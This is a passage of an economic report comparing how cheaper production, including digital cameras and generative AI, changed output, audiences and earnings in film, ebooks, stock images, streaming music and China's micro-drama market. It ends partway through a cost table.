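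Other changes in the same period make it hard to isolate the effect of cheap production. *Globalization and the Rise of Action Movies in Hollywood* (2021) attributes Hollywood's growing reliance on a few blockbusters to foreign markets, where audiences favored action films. This demand could have made hits more dominant even if the number of small films had stayed the same.

### What creators earned

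According to tax records used by Waldfogel, the number of self-employed Americans without staff in film, music, publishing and the arts doubled from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016. Their total income rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion after inflation, so their average income fell from about $30,000 to $24,000. All of that fall had happened by 2009.

These figures are film-makers' receipts before costs. They also omit anyone who took in less than $1,000, a group that must include many of the people who made the thousands of films that nobody reviewed.

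Although creators' average earnings fell, earnings in the middle and near the top of each group were fairly stable in a large household survey that covers actors, directors, writers, musicians and photographers. Earnings near the bottom fell a lot. Waldfogel tentatively suggests that newcomers with small incomes pulled the average down. He couldn't follow the same people over time, so he can't rule out that some established creators lost income to newcomers.

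On this evidence, cheaper production let many more people take part without making creative careers pay better. That fits both the model in which newcomers keep entering until a typical work just covers its cost and the idea that many people make films partly for the satisfaction.

### How a generative model differs from a camera

A cheap digital camera made little difference to expensive films. Waldfogel notes that it cost about 1% as much as a professional film camera, but that the saving is "not material" to a $100 million budget. Generative tools can cut much larger costs, such as visual effects, crowds and sets. They therefore matter to big studios too, and they allow much more of the escalation that Waterman described, in which producers spend the savings on more spectacle, than digital cameras did.

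Digital cameras and AI generation also help different kinds of film. As the number of American films grew, action films fell from 25% of the total in 1980 to 11% in 2012, while dramas rose from 18% to 30%, probably because dramas cost less to shoot. The mix hardly changed among the 200 most popular films of each year, with about a quarter action films and just under a fifth dramas in both 1980 and 2012. The digital boom mostly added the kinds of film that people without money could make, which did not always draw large audiences. Someone who can generate a battle with AI can attempt an action film. If newcomers' films missed the top 200 because they lacked spectacle, they should do better this time. If the reason was stars, marketing or storytelling, the main result will be more action films that few people see.

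Waldfogel observes that one person or a small group can make a book or a song, while video usually needs more people. Digital cameras didn't change that, because someone still had to act, light the scene and hold the microphone. An AI model can supply the actors and the setting, so one person can now make something that looks like a film. Film may therefore become more like publishing, where self-published titles rose from about 85,000 in 2008 to almost 400,000 in 2012. By 2014 they made up more than a tenth of best sellers. That is a faster rise than film had in the digital era.

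Digital cameras arrived along with new ways to reach viewers, so film-makers could sell work that had previously had no outlet. Generative tools lower F but don't open a new way to reach viewers. Film-makers today release their work on services that already carry more than their subscribers can watch, and M may be a bigger obstacle than it was in 2008. The digital era may therefore be too favorable a guide to what lower production costs can do on their own.

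A camera also leaves the quality of the idea and the performance largely to the people using it, whereas AI generates images itself. AI might improve beginners' work, or make many films look alike, as in Chaimanowong's model of creators who accept whatever the tool tends to produce. It could also change how well producers can predict a film's success. Budget was one of the facts behind Waldfogel's 57%, and it will be a less useful predictor if cheap films can look expensive. Film would then become more like television, where the titles that looked unpromising drew half of the audience. Success would become easier to predict if producers first tested rough AI versions on viewers.

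## Books, images and music after generative tools arrived

By late 2022, language and image models were good enough for people to sell work made with them, so authors and illustrators have for several years had the kind of tools that film-makers are only now getting. Economists have counted what reached the market in those years and how much of it people used. In one respect, these markets are a better guide to AI film production than the switch to digital cameras, because generative tools, unlike cameras, do part of the creative work.

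### Three times as many ebooks

From 2020 to the middle of 2022, about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month. By late 2025 the figure was more than 300,000. Reimers and Waldfogel asked whether readers benefited from the increase.

They took a random sample of about 333,000 titles, spread evenly over 30 categories and six years, and weighted it to represent the roughly 10 million ebooks released in those years. To follow individual authors, they also collected all 479,000 ebooks released between 2008 and 2025 in eight narrow subcategories, such as economics and mysteries with female detectives.

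Amazon doesn't publish sales, so the paper measured a book's use by the number of people who had rated it. Seven months after publication, ratings and estimated sales in a separate dataset had a correlation of about 0.6. A book from 2020 has had longer to collect ratings than one from 2025, so the paper recorded each book's count twice, about a month apart, to see how fast books of each age gain ratings, and projected every count forward to the age of five years. For the newest books, this extends a few weeks or months of ratings to five years. It also assumes that AI-written books keep gaining ratings as fast as other books of the same age, which will take time to check.

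Reimers and Waldfogel later ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through Pangram Labs' AI-text detector. It flagged almost no titles from before 2023. The flagged titles, called "AI books" from here on, made up 30% of those from 2023 and 45% of those from 2024, and their share passed 60% during 2025. This fits the growth in releases. If people kept writing 100,000 books a month without AI, and the rest of a 300,000-book month were AI books, those would be two-thirds of the total.

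Growth varied widely by genre. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 5.3 for self-help, 3.1 for romance, and 1.3 for literature and fiction. Comics and graphic novels, the category in the data closest to film, grew by half and had the lowest AI share. But the detector checks only text, so it would miss AI-generated pictures.

In the eight subcategories, the tenth most prolific author each year used to publish about 20 books, but in 2025 published more than 100. One author had 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total.

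The average new book found fewer readers after 2022, and the drop was larger in categories where releases grew faster. In the January 2026 version of the study, books at a given rank gained ratings only below the top 100 new titles a month in each category. With newer data, there was no clear gain within the top 200. Below about 600th place, a category with 10% more releases had roughly 12% more ratings at any given rank.

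Books at these middle ranks usually sell few copies. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 100th-ranked new book of the month in its category sells a median of 686 copies in five years, and the 1,000th sells a median of 57. The averages are higher, at 2,291 and 397, because some books at those ranks sell far more. A book with 57 buyers is still useful to someone, but a film with that few would probably not cover its costs.

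### How the estimated gain to readers shrank

In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel put the gain to readers at "a quarter to a half". They used the nested logit formula to value two hypothetical worlds, one where every book in existence came from the pre-AI process of 2020–22 and one where every book came from the process of 2023–25. If the later process had produced no more books than the earlier one, readers would have been 13% worse off, because the average book was less popular. But it produced 6.7 million books instead of 3.6 million, which made readers 21% better off. Tripling the pre-AI number would have made them 53% better off.

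The National Bureau of Economic Research, which publishes the paper, reported much lower gains of about 5% and 10% in its summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), dated 1 May. The comparison and the 13% loss were the same, and the summary gave no reason for the change. It still describes the January samples, so it probably reflects a revision in between.

A later full revision, from May 2026, used the AI detector and measured something different. It took all the new books of one year, removed the AI books, and calculated how much less the remaining books would be worth to readers than the full set. In the abstract of the newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The May abstract gave the increase as seven percent.

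| Version | Comparison | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | All books from the 2023–25 process against all books from the 2020–22 process | 21% at actual numbers, 53% if releases tripled |
| NBER summary, 1 May 2026 | The same | About 5% and about 10% |
| Revision of May 2026 | One year's new books, with and without the AI books | 0.44% for 2023, 3.26% for 2024, 7.23% for 2025 |
| Current version | Effect of AI books | "Only modestly" |

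A modest gain is therefore the standing estimate, and the 7% for 2025 is best treated as the last number attached to it.

Two changes explain why the May figures are so far below the January ones. The January version had no way to identify which books contained AI text, so it attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. The May version counts only books in which the detector found AI text, which may understate AI's effect because it leaves out authors who planned or researched a book with a chatbot and then wrote it themselves. The January version also described a distant future in which AI-era books had replaced the whole stock, while the May version covers the new books of a single year. Readers can still choose from all the older books, so the gain is less than 7% of everything they get from reading.

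The 7% also depends on σ, which measures how alike readers find books. With σ at 0.25 the gain is 9.8%, and at 0.75 it is 3.2%. All three results imply that AI books will draw about 12% of the readers of 2025's new books, despite being more than half of the titles. They differ in how many of those readers come from other books. Under the formula, a bit over 40% of the AI books' readership is business stealing at the preferred value of 0.443, and the rest is extra reading. At 0.75, about three-quarters is business stealing. The 0.443 comes from earlier work on books, done before any were written with language models.

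### What happened to human authors

Authors who were already publishing before language models kept a steady output until the middle of 2023, then published more. According to the current abstract, their output of books without AI text has been stable, so the increase came from books that contain it. The number of human-written books, and how much people read them, also stayed about the same.

AI books do worse than human-written ones, but much of the gap comes from who uses the tools. More than 40% of the books by authors who first appeared after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors, and the established authors who used it tended to be less successful. In 2023, AI books in the eight subcategories got 89% fewer ratings than other books, but the gap was 35% when Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author. By 2025 the overall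 gap had narrowed to 78% and the same-author gap had narrowed too, apparently because the models had improved, and they have improved a great deal since.

Authors' earnings are a separate matter, because a writer can publish more books and make less from each. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses daily sales figures from one of the five big publishers. It covers 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and the full text of each was run through Pangram's AI detector. The detector flagged more than 25% of the text as AI-generated in a fifth of the novels. These novels had 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, close to the 12% that Reimers and Waldfogel's results imply for a different set of books.

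AI-heavy novels were also less likely to be hits. About 2.7% of them made the top 5% by early sales, against about 6.2% of novels with no AI text. At those rates, an author who could write three AI-heavy novels in the time one ordinary novel takes would still have slightly more hits. The top AI-heavy novel brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year, and one producer's eight titles together brought in $1.7 million. Other authors rely on volume. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes an author using the name Coral Hart who published 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names and reportedly sold 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per book.

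Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this flood has cut what everyone earns. Their main finding is that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the sample contains only novels released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore covers three months of releases, and the last covers more than three years' worth. Older books usually sell less than new ones, so revenue per selling title would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had used AI.

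A fairer test is what a novel earns within 90 days of release. This was lower for novels from 2025 than for those from 2023 in six of eight genres. When Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the low earnings of AI novels can't be the whole explanation. Earnings rose in 2024 before they fell. The one genre without a decline was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where novels without AI text earned 35% more. AI came to that genre last and was used least there, which fits the argument, but one genre is a small control group, and fantasy could have been doing well for other reasons.

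Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's book subscription, offers unlimited reading for $12 a month. In genres where it includes a larger share of the novels, the sales lead of human-written novels over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited or Netflix pay nothing extra to try an unknown title, so titles in a subscription are probably closer substitutes than titles sold one at a time.

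The two studies are compatible. If AI books took 12% of readers and a bit under half of those came from other books, human-written books would have lost about 5% of their readers, which would be hard to see in ratings that vary so much from book to book. The loss may well be larger in self-published genre fiction, where readers want more of something familiar. The best-selling AI-heavy novels also seem to be more derivative. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each novel consists of phrases of five or more words that appear in only a few earlier books and nowhere on the web. The share was 45% for the top 50 AI-heavy novels, 38% for the top 50 without AI text, and 19% for novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI-heavy best sellers, those with more of these phrases earned more.

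### A marketplace for stock images

The loss for people who work without AI is much clearer on image sites. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, where journalists and businesses pay a subscription to use pictures. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site kept its ban on AI-generated images of real brands because of copyright.

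This gave Goldberg and Lam a control group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. They then compared the 395 branded markets, such as "Starbucks", which stayed closed to AI, with the others, such as "tennis ball". Together, the markets contained about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. Every image had the same price, which did not change, so any effect had to come through the number and kind of images.

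Once the policy was in force, markets open to AI differed from what the closed markets would predict by these amounts:

| Per month | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| New images that found a buyer | +48% | −32% |

Some human artists left before any AI images were on sale under the policy. Output of images made without AI was already down 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start.

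If 100 human-made images used to find a buyer in a given time, the table implies that about 68 now do, along with about 80 AI images. So up to 40% of the AI images' sales may have replaced sales of human-made images, and the rest would be new. This calculation is rough, and Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times. If a buyer picks a new picture instead of a popular old one, their measure counts that as growth. They think most images sell only once, because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used, but they can't rule out this kind of switching.

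The share of new images that sold fell by about 5 percentage points in markets where it had been 24%. This is the crowding described in the theory section, although here the audience also grew.

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model that predicted from an image whether it would sell, trained on sales from before AI images arrived. By this measure, the average new image improved slightly, by 0.45 points from an average of 49.4. Images made without AI improved by about a quarter as much, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones. But a model trained on those earlier sales can't detect whether buyers are growing tired of how AI images look, so it is a limited guide to how people see them.

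To check whether the new images differed from the old ones, they converted each image into a list of about a thousand numbers describing its content and measured the distances between the lists. The spread of new images in a market rose by about 6%, while the spread of new images made without AI fell by about 4%. In the sample of markets they plotted, AI images mostly appeared in areas that previously had few pictures, then crowded those areas.

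The effect varied with the kind of picture. In markets for pictures of people, total output rose 145% and human-made output fell 17%. In other markets, total output rose 87% and human-made output fell 23%. Pictures of people are expensive to shoot because someone has to hire the models, so AI saves more money there. But the site requires a signed release for anybody who can be recognised, which photographers with real models can supply more easily than AI sellers can. Small, specialised markets had the largest proportional gains in images and sales, but their production switched almost completely to AI.

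Reimers and Waldfogel note that their finding of no displacement among authors differs from the results for images, including those from a study of the art site Pixiv. One possible reason is that readers look for an established author by name, while someone buying a picture of a tennis ball doesn't care who took it.

### AI songs on Deezer

No one has published a study of music as careful as these. The best numbers come from the French streaming service Deezer, which began detecting fully AI-generated tracks early in 2025 and reports on them regularly. The newest figures are in PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* (July 2026), and the earlier ones are in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) and the outlet's later reports.

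| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | about 70,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | more than half on the busiest days |

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If the 85% figure is right, genuine plays of AI tracks made up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

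The fraud works because a streaming service pays royalties out of a limited pool. Every payment a fraudster extracts with fake plays leaves less for musicians, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A fraudster needs many tracks to spread the plays thinly enough to look normal, and AI can produce them for almost nothing. Many of the 90,000 daily uploads are therefore probably not meant to find listeners, so the upload count is a poor measure of creative output.

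The 1–3% share of streams is a poor measure of how much listeners want AI music, because Deezer works to keep the figure low. It tags AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million of them, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and it planned to let users hide AI music from search as well. It also now deletes AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. The share of streams also isn't directly comparable with the share of uploads, which covers only new tracks, because most of what people play is older.

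Deezer's own data show that 57% of users have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74% think they have none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track is enough to count, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of how much AI music they listen to. The data do suggest that many listeners will keep an AI track they come across without noticing what it is.

Amazon asks authors whether a book is AI-generated but doesn't tell readers, and AI books get about 12% of the readers of new books. Deezer labels AI tracks and stops promoting them, and hardly anyone hears them. The difference therefore reflects the two companies' policies as much as differences between book and music audiences.

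### How far this applies to film

The markets for books and images resemble film in the two ways that matter most to the optimists. Cheaper tools brought in many more producers within about three years, and at least some of the newcomers' work became popular without a gatekeeper picking it. Film is probably less favorable on the second point. Waldfogel found that film audiences are much easier to forecast than those of best-selling books, so fewer unpromising-looking films should turn out to be popular.

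If film followed the same pattern as ebooks, the gains for viewers would start roughly where cinema releases end. Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the top 200 ebooks in each category, so readers gained from lower-ranked books. Before the boom, 100,000 new ebooks came out each month, or about 3,300 in an average category, which made the top 200 roughly the top 6%. The top 6% of the nearly 7,000 American films of 2012 would be about 420 films, and cinemas showed only 534 of the films made in 2010. This estimate only converts one market's ranking into another's, and AI books were moving up the rankings in 2025, so the line may well have shifted since.

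Cost is the clearest difference between ebooks and film. One service that Reimers and Waldfogel mention promises a finished book in under 30 minutes. If Coral Hart keeps $3 from each copy (an invented figure), a romance that sells 250 copies earns her $750, which is good pay for a day's work. A film-maker who spends $50,000 on an AI-made feature and earns $3 a viewer needs about 16,700 viewers to break even. As long as a finished hour of film costs thousands of dollars, fewer people will pay to make something they have little faith in, so film should attract fewer hopeless entries than ebooks did. It will also get fewer unexpected successes. If the cost of a finished hour falls far enough, the film market will start to look more like the Kindle store.

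Trying an unknown film takes far longer than trying an unknown song or stock image. But a novel takes longer still, and readers have taken up some AI books, so the time a film needs can't by itself keep audiences away from unfamiliar titles. A bad choice of film still wastes more time than a bad choice of image, which is a reason to expect viewers to rely on familiar names and recommendations more than image buyers do.

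People also watch films together, which favors titles with broad appeal. Suppose 70% of people would enjoy a mainstream film and 30% would enjoy a niche one. The mainstream film is a little over twice as likely to please someone watching alone. For a family of four with independent tastes, the chance that everyone enjoys the film is 24% for the mainstream one and 0.8% for the niche one, a 30-fold difference. Viewers may also want to see what their friends are talking about. Image buyers, by contrast, usually want a picture that nobody else has used, so results from the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied probably overstate the value of extra variety to a film audience. Someone watching alone on a phone is more like a romance novel reader, who doesn't have to choose something that suits a group.

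Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that genre fiction was vulnerable to a flood of AI-made books because entry was cheap, readers came back for familiar kinds of story, they found new books through shared rankings and recommendations, and they weren't told which books used AI. They expect similar results wherever the same conditions hold. They name music, stock media and short-form writing as markets that meet several of the conditions, but they don't include film. A feature film usually needs an advertising campaign, which AI does little to make cheaper. A flood of features without campaigns would take few viewers from the films that have them and please few people. Serials made for phones fit the conditions better, since viewers find them in a feed and come back for the same few plots.

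## China's micro-dramas, where most new titles are now AI-made

China's market for micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones, is larger than the rest of the world's combined. One common format has 80 episodes and runs for about 100 minutes in total, roughly the length of a feature film. Yicai's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026) cites the broadcasting regulator's figures of more than 800 million viewers and a market that passed 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) in 2025. Chinese cinemas took in about half as much that year. In the first months of 2026, most producers of new titles switched from cameras to generative models. Of all video markets, this one comes closest to a full-scale test of whether cheap production leads to more works that people watch.

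### How a micro-drama earns money

Viewers come across micro-dramas in the feeds of short-video apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or in dedicated apps such as Hongguo. ByteDance owns both. *AI漫剧市场发展趋势洞察* (2026) ("Trends in the AI comic-drama market"), from the data firm ENDATA (艺恩), describes three ways producers get paid: the app shares advertising income from free viewing, viewers pay to unlock episodes, or a subscription service pays for the time its members spend watching. *中国微短剧行业发展白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper by the industry's trade body, the China Netcasting Services Association (中国网络视听协会), estimates that free viewing accounted for two-thirds of the market in 2025.

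Producers and distributors also buy ads that put clips in people's feeds and lead them to the serial. *AI短剧的真相* ("The truth about AI short dramas"; 舒书, 2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, puts these ads at about 70% of a title's total cost. That is plausible but may be too high. In mid-2025, *2025年H1微短剧行业数据报告* (DataEye研究院, 2025), from a Shenzhen firm that tracks the business, forecast 42.3 billion yuan of ad spending in a market of 63.4 billion, or 67%. DataEye later raised its estimate of the market to 100 billion, which would lower the share to 42% if ad spending stayed the same.

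If M, the cost of marketing and distribution, is 70% of the total, cutting F by 90% lowers the total cost by only 27%.

Until early 2026, some producers also had a guarantee, a fixed payment from the platform regardless of viewership. According to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), Hongguo offered contractors 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title and spent 2.5 billion yuan on its incentives in 2025. If all of that went on guarantees, it paid for about 7,000 to 12,500 titles. A producer with such a deal could profit from a serial that nobody watched, because the platform bore the risk of it finding no audience.

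### The new model and the old guarantees

Before ByteDance released its video-generation model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, most AI titles were animated serials called comic dramas. Seedance 2.0 made lifelike human characters practical. By June, more than 70% of new AI titles on Douyin imitated live action, according to the China Securities Journal article *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑* ("AI short dramas pass 22 billion yuan in half a year") (杨, 2026). The newsletter article *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of short-drama producers use Seedance.

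Estimates of the saving vary because they describe different kinds of serial.

| Production cost of a title, in yuan | Live action | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, for 100 minutes | 500,000–1 million | 50,000–100,000 |
| 舒书, for a premium paid title and an AI imitation of live action | about 1.5 million | under 200,000 |
| Caixin, for a title on Hongguo's scale | 300,000–400,000 | under 100,000, sometimes under 20,000 |

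A saving of 80–90% is a fair summary. But the netcasting association had already put the cost of an ordinary AI imitation of live action at about 1,000 yuan a minute in 2025, or 100,000 yuan for 100 minutes. So Seedance 2.0 seems to have changed what that money could buy more than it changed the price.

Costs then moved in both directions. Caixin found contract producers who had cut their prices from 800–1,000 yuan a minute to 200, close to the cost of the computing alone. But *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* ("Only one hit in 1,000 AI comic dramas"; 乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026) quotes a film producer who said that the cost had risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to 3,000 or even 5,000 in half a year. At 5,000 yuan a minute, a 100-minute serial costs as much as a live-action one. Higher computing prices explain some of the rise, but producers also pay for better images to stand out, much as Waterman's model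 of film spending would predict.

Lower costs were only part of the reason producers switched to AI. In late February, as producers were getting to know Seedance 2.0, Hongguo cancelled its guarantees for mid-sized live-action contractors. Caixin describes a producer in Zhengzhou who then halted live-action projects, gave up the deposits and moved to AI. Because live-action producers lost a safe income and gained a cheap alternative at almost the same time, the collapse in filming can't show how much effect either change would have had alone.

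### Was it really seventeen times as many titles?

Cao Shumin, who heads the regulator, said in November that nearly 550,000 micro-dramas had come out in the first ten months of 2026, close to 17 times the total for all of 2025. That is about 1,800 a day. She said more than 94% of them were AI dramas. The trade association's counts are inconsistent with hers. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) gives the association's figures for the first two quarters.

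| Period of 2026 | Counted by | Titles | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Association | 128,000 | 95% |
| April–June | Association | 239,000 | 64% |
| January–August | Regulator | 430,000 | over 90% |
| January–October | Regulator | nearly 550,000 | over 94% |

The association's figures for the two quarters add up to 367,000 titles, about 75% of them AI-made. The regulator's total through August is only 63,000 higher. Xu points out that even if all 63,000 were AI-made, the AI share through August could not exceed 78.6%.

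The most likely explanation is that the two bodies sort titles differently. The association counted 86,000 live-action titles in the second quarter, up from about 6,000 non-AI titles in the first, while crews were out of work. 乐 and colleagues put live-action launches at 1,934 a month at the start of the year and 1,629 in June, or about 5,000 a quarter, so most of the 86,000 cannot be newly filmed serials. Xu suspects that animated titles are the main cause. 舒书 says the association also counts longer serials and television programmes, but this would explain the jump in its figures only if it widened its coverage between the two quarters.

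The 2025 total is a bigger problem for the claim of a seventeenfold rise. In the first eight months of that year, platforms released more than 140,000 vertical serials, largely because uploaders were re-cutting and reposting old ones. The association estimated that only about 40,000 newly made titles would come out in the whole year. The regulator's figure for 2025 works out at about 32,000, which is close to that estimate. If its 2026 count includes re-cut uploads, the seventeenfold figure overstates the increase.

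DataEye's count of uploads to Douyin suggests smaller growth. The monthly figures in DataEye研究院's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (2026) add up to about 86,000 new titles of all kinds in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Douyin gained 221,900 AI and animated titles alone, about 2.6 times as many. The early 2025 total presumably includes re-cut serials, so original work probably grew between 2.6 and 17 times. Even the lower figure is far more than the growth in film after digital cameras.

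### Who watched them

In the first quarter, AI dramas had 4% of "core plays", according to a guide by the association that Xu cites second-hand. Xu could not find a definition of the term. If the figure is right, the 6,000 or so non-AI titles had 96% of the plays, and the average non-AI title had about 490 times as many as the average of the 122,000 AI titles.

DataEye is the source of two contradictory sets of figures for the Spring Festival holiday in February. In the set that Xu cites, AI titles outnumbered live-action titles 50 to 1, but live-action titles had 25 times as many plays in total. AI therefore again had about 4% of viewing, and the average live-action title had 1,250 times as many plays as the average AI title. But GMT8 Press' *AI reshapes the production mode of short drama* (2026) reports 8.67 billion views across all platforms, nearly 30% of them for AI dramas. With the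 same ratio of titles, the gap per title would be about 120 times.

The second set must cover only some viewing, perhaps titles on a popularity chart. Its total for the whole holiday is 8.67 billion plays, but micro-dramas on Douyin alone had 219 billion in December 2025, or about 7 billion a day. The 4% is therefore the better estimate for the winter.

These ratios compare averages, and a few very popular serials greatly raise the live-action average. Live-action producers also had bigger advertising budgets. So the ratios don't show that the same story would have had hundreds of times the audience if it had been made in live action.

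By the summer, AI titles were doing much better. They had 515.7 billion plays on Douyin in the first half of the year, including 155.8 billion in June. If total micro-drama plays on the app were about the same in June as in December 2025, AI titles accounted for roughly 70% of them. If the total had grown by another 62%, as it did in the second half of 2025, their share was about 44%. Both shares are estimates, but each is more than ten times the 4% of the winter.

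Hongguo's chart changed in the same direction. Live-action serials held all ten of the top places on 19 March but only four on 20 July, according to 乐 and colleagues. 舒书 notes that other tracking firms still find AI's share of effective plays far below its share of output. That would be true if, for example, AI serials made up 90% of new titles and had half of the plays.

Dividing 515.7 billion plays by 221,900 titles gives an average of about 2.3 million plays per title. If each episode started counts as one play, as is usual on video platforms, and a serial has 80 episodes, that equals about 29,000 complete viewings. The average for all titles on Douyin in the first half of 2025, calculated the same way, was 5.4 million plays. So the average AI title got less than half as many plays as the average title a year earlier, a far smaller gap than 490 times. Both averages probably overstate how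 many plays new releases get, since older serials account for some of the plays.

杨 reports that average plays per comic drama rose from 789,000 in January to 4.13 million in June and takes this as a sign of improving quality. But June's 155.8 billion plays divided by 4.13 million gives about 37,700 titles, which is roughly one month's new releases. The average seems to divide the plays of all serials, old and new, by the number of new ones. June's plays average about 700,000 per title across all 221,900 titles.

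### Whether there were more hits

Articles on the boom often quote a hit rate of 0.47%, from DataEye's count for the first half of 2026. Of the 221,900 AI and animated titles on Douyin, 1,055 passed 100 million plays. More than 12,000 passed 10 million, and about 2,900, or just under 1.3%, reached 50 million, the break-even point in the figures Xu cites. 舒书 defines the 0.47% as the share of titles that earned more than their distributors spent on advertising them, but 1,055 divided by 221,900 gives the same figure, so the threshold must be plays.

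The number of hits can rise even when the hit rate is low or falling. According to ENDATA's report, the share of AI comic dramas with more than 100 million plays fell by about a third, from 0.18% in December 2025 to 0.117% in February 2026. Over the same two months, the number in circulation rose from 50,617 to 127,800. That works out to about 91 hits in December and 150 in February, an increase of nearly two-thirds.

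To see whether the whole market had more hits, we need the 2025 count at the same threshold. DataEye's report on that year gives the number of new titles that passed 100 million plays in their release month.

| Titles new to Douyin | Number | Passed 100 million plays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, all kinds | about 86,000 | 271, in the month of release | 0.31% |
| Second half of 2025, all kinds | about 112,000 | 875, in the month of release | 0.78% |
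| First half of 2026, AI and animated only | 221,900 | 1,055, by the end of June | 0.47% |

AI titles alone therefore produced more hits than all new titles did in either half of 2025. The comparison favors 2026, because a serial released in January 2026 had nearly six months to reach the mark, while the 2025 figures allow a month at most. Another DataEye count favors 2025, because it includes titles of any age. The number of titles above 100 million plays rose from 1,175 in January 2025 to 2,469 in June and 5,427 in December. Nearly 3,000 titles passed 100 million plays in the second half of 2025, but many had been out for months.

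April is a slightly better comparison. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 267 of the 44,200 AI dramas added to Douyin that month had passed 100 million plays by the end of May. The best month of 2025 was September, when 178 new titles passed 100 million plays by the end of the month.

None of this includes the live-action hits of 2026. Studios filmed far fewer serials than before, so some of the AI hits must have replaced live-action ones. The total number of hits seems likely to have held up and perhaps grown somewhat, but by far less than the number of titles.

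The biggest AI hits now match the biggest live-action ones. One AI serial, about an exiled wife who raises a war hero on the frontier, had 2.13 billion plays in June alone, while the most-played live-action title of 2025 had 1.62 billion all year. Among ebooks, by contrast, the top 200 new titles in each category did not improve.

The audience grew too. The research firm QuestMobile counted 245 million monthly users of Hongguo in October 2025 and 430 million in September 2026, an increase of 76% in eleven months. But the app had already grown by 55% in the ten months before October 2025, when almost all its most popular serials were live action. People clearly had time for more micro-dramas, contrary to the model of fixed viewing hours, but AI may not be the reason they watched more.

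### Where the savings went

DataEye estimates that the market grew from 50.5 billion yuan in 2024 to 100 billion in 2025, and it forecast about 121 billion for 2026. *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang 2026), a Xinhua report, gives a similar forecast of more than 120 billion from a Beijing industry association. The same report puts the number of titles in nine months at about 15 times the total for all of 2025. The two forecasts imply that revenue will grow by about a fifth in 2026, more slowly than before the AI boom. Chen Ruiqing, the chairman of the micro-drama company Dianzhong, told 杨 that the market might pass 150 billion yuan in 2026. DataEye's total includes money that the platforms themselves invest, so it doesn't measure only what viewers and advertisers pay.

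By the official counts, the market earned about 3 million yuan per new title in 2025. At the pace of the first ten months, 2026 would bring about 660,000 titles and 120 billion yuan, or 180,000 yuan each. If 70% of that goes to advertising, 54,000 yuan is left, close to the lower end of Xu's range for the cost of making an AI title. This would be expected if producers keep entering until a typical title only just covers its cost, but the figures are too rough to prove it, because older serials earn some of the money and the 2025 count left out re-cut serials.

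It isn't clear how much of the new income came at the expense of live action. According to 杨, AI dramas brought in more than 22 billion yuan from January to May and might reach 40 billion in the year, up from the nearly 20 billion that DataEye estimated for animated serials in 2025. If the whole market reaches the forecast 120 billion, everything else would bring in 80 billion, about the same as in 2025, and AI dramas would account for roughly all of the market's growth. Live action had been growing fast until then, however, so a flat year may mean it lost income it would otherwise have gained.

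Payments to producers fell sharply. One industry veteran told 乐 and colleagues that an ordinary serial used to earn 800 to 1,000 yuan per 10,000 plays and might now earn 100. 舒书 reports a smaller fall, from about 600 yuan per 10,000 plays in late 2025 to between 150 and 300. Many platforms also stopped offering guarantees to AI producers.

These lower payments cancel much of the saving from AI. The table uses the midpoints of Xu's cost ranges to show how many plays a producer needs to cover only the cost of making a serial, with no advertising.

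| | Live action at the old rate | AI-made at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | 750,000 yuan | 75,000 yuan |
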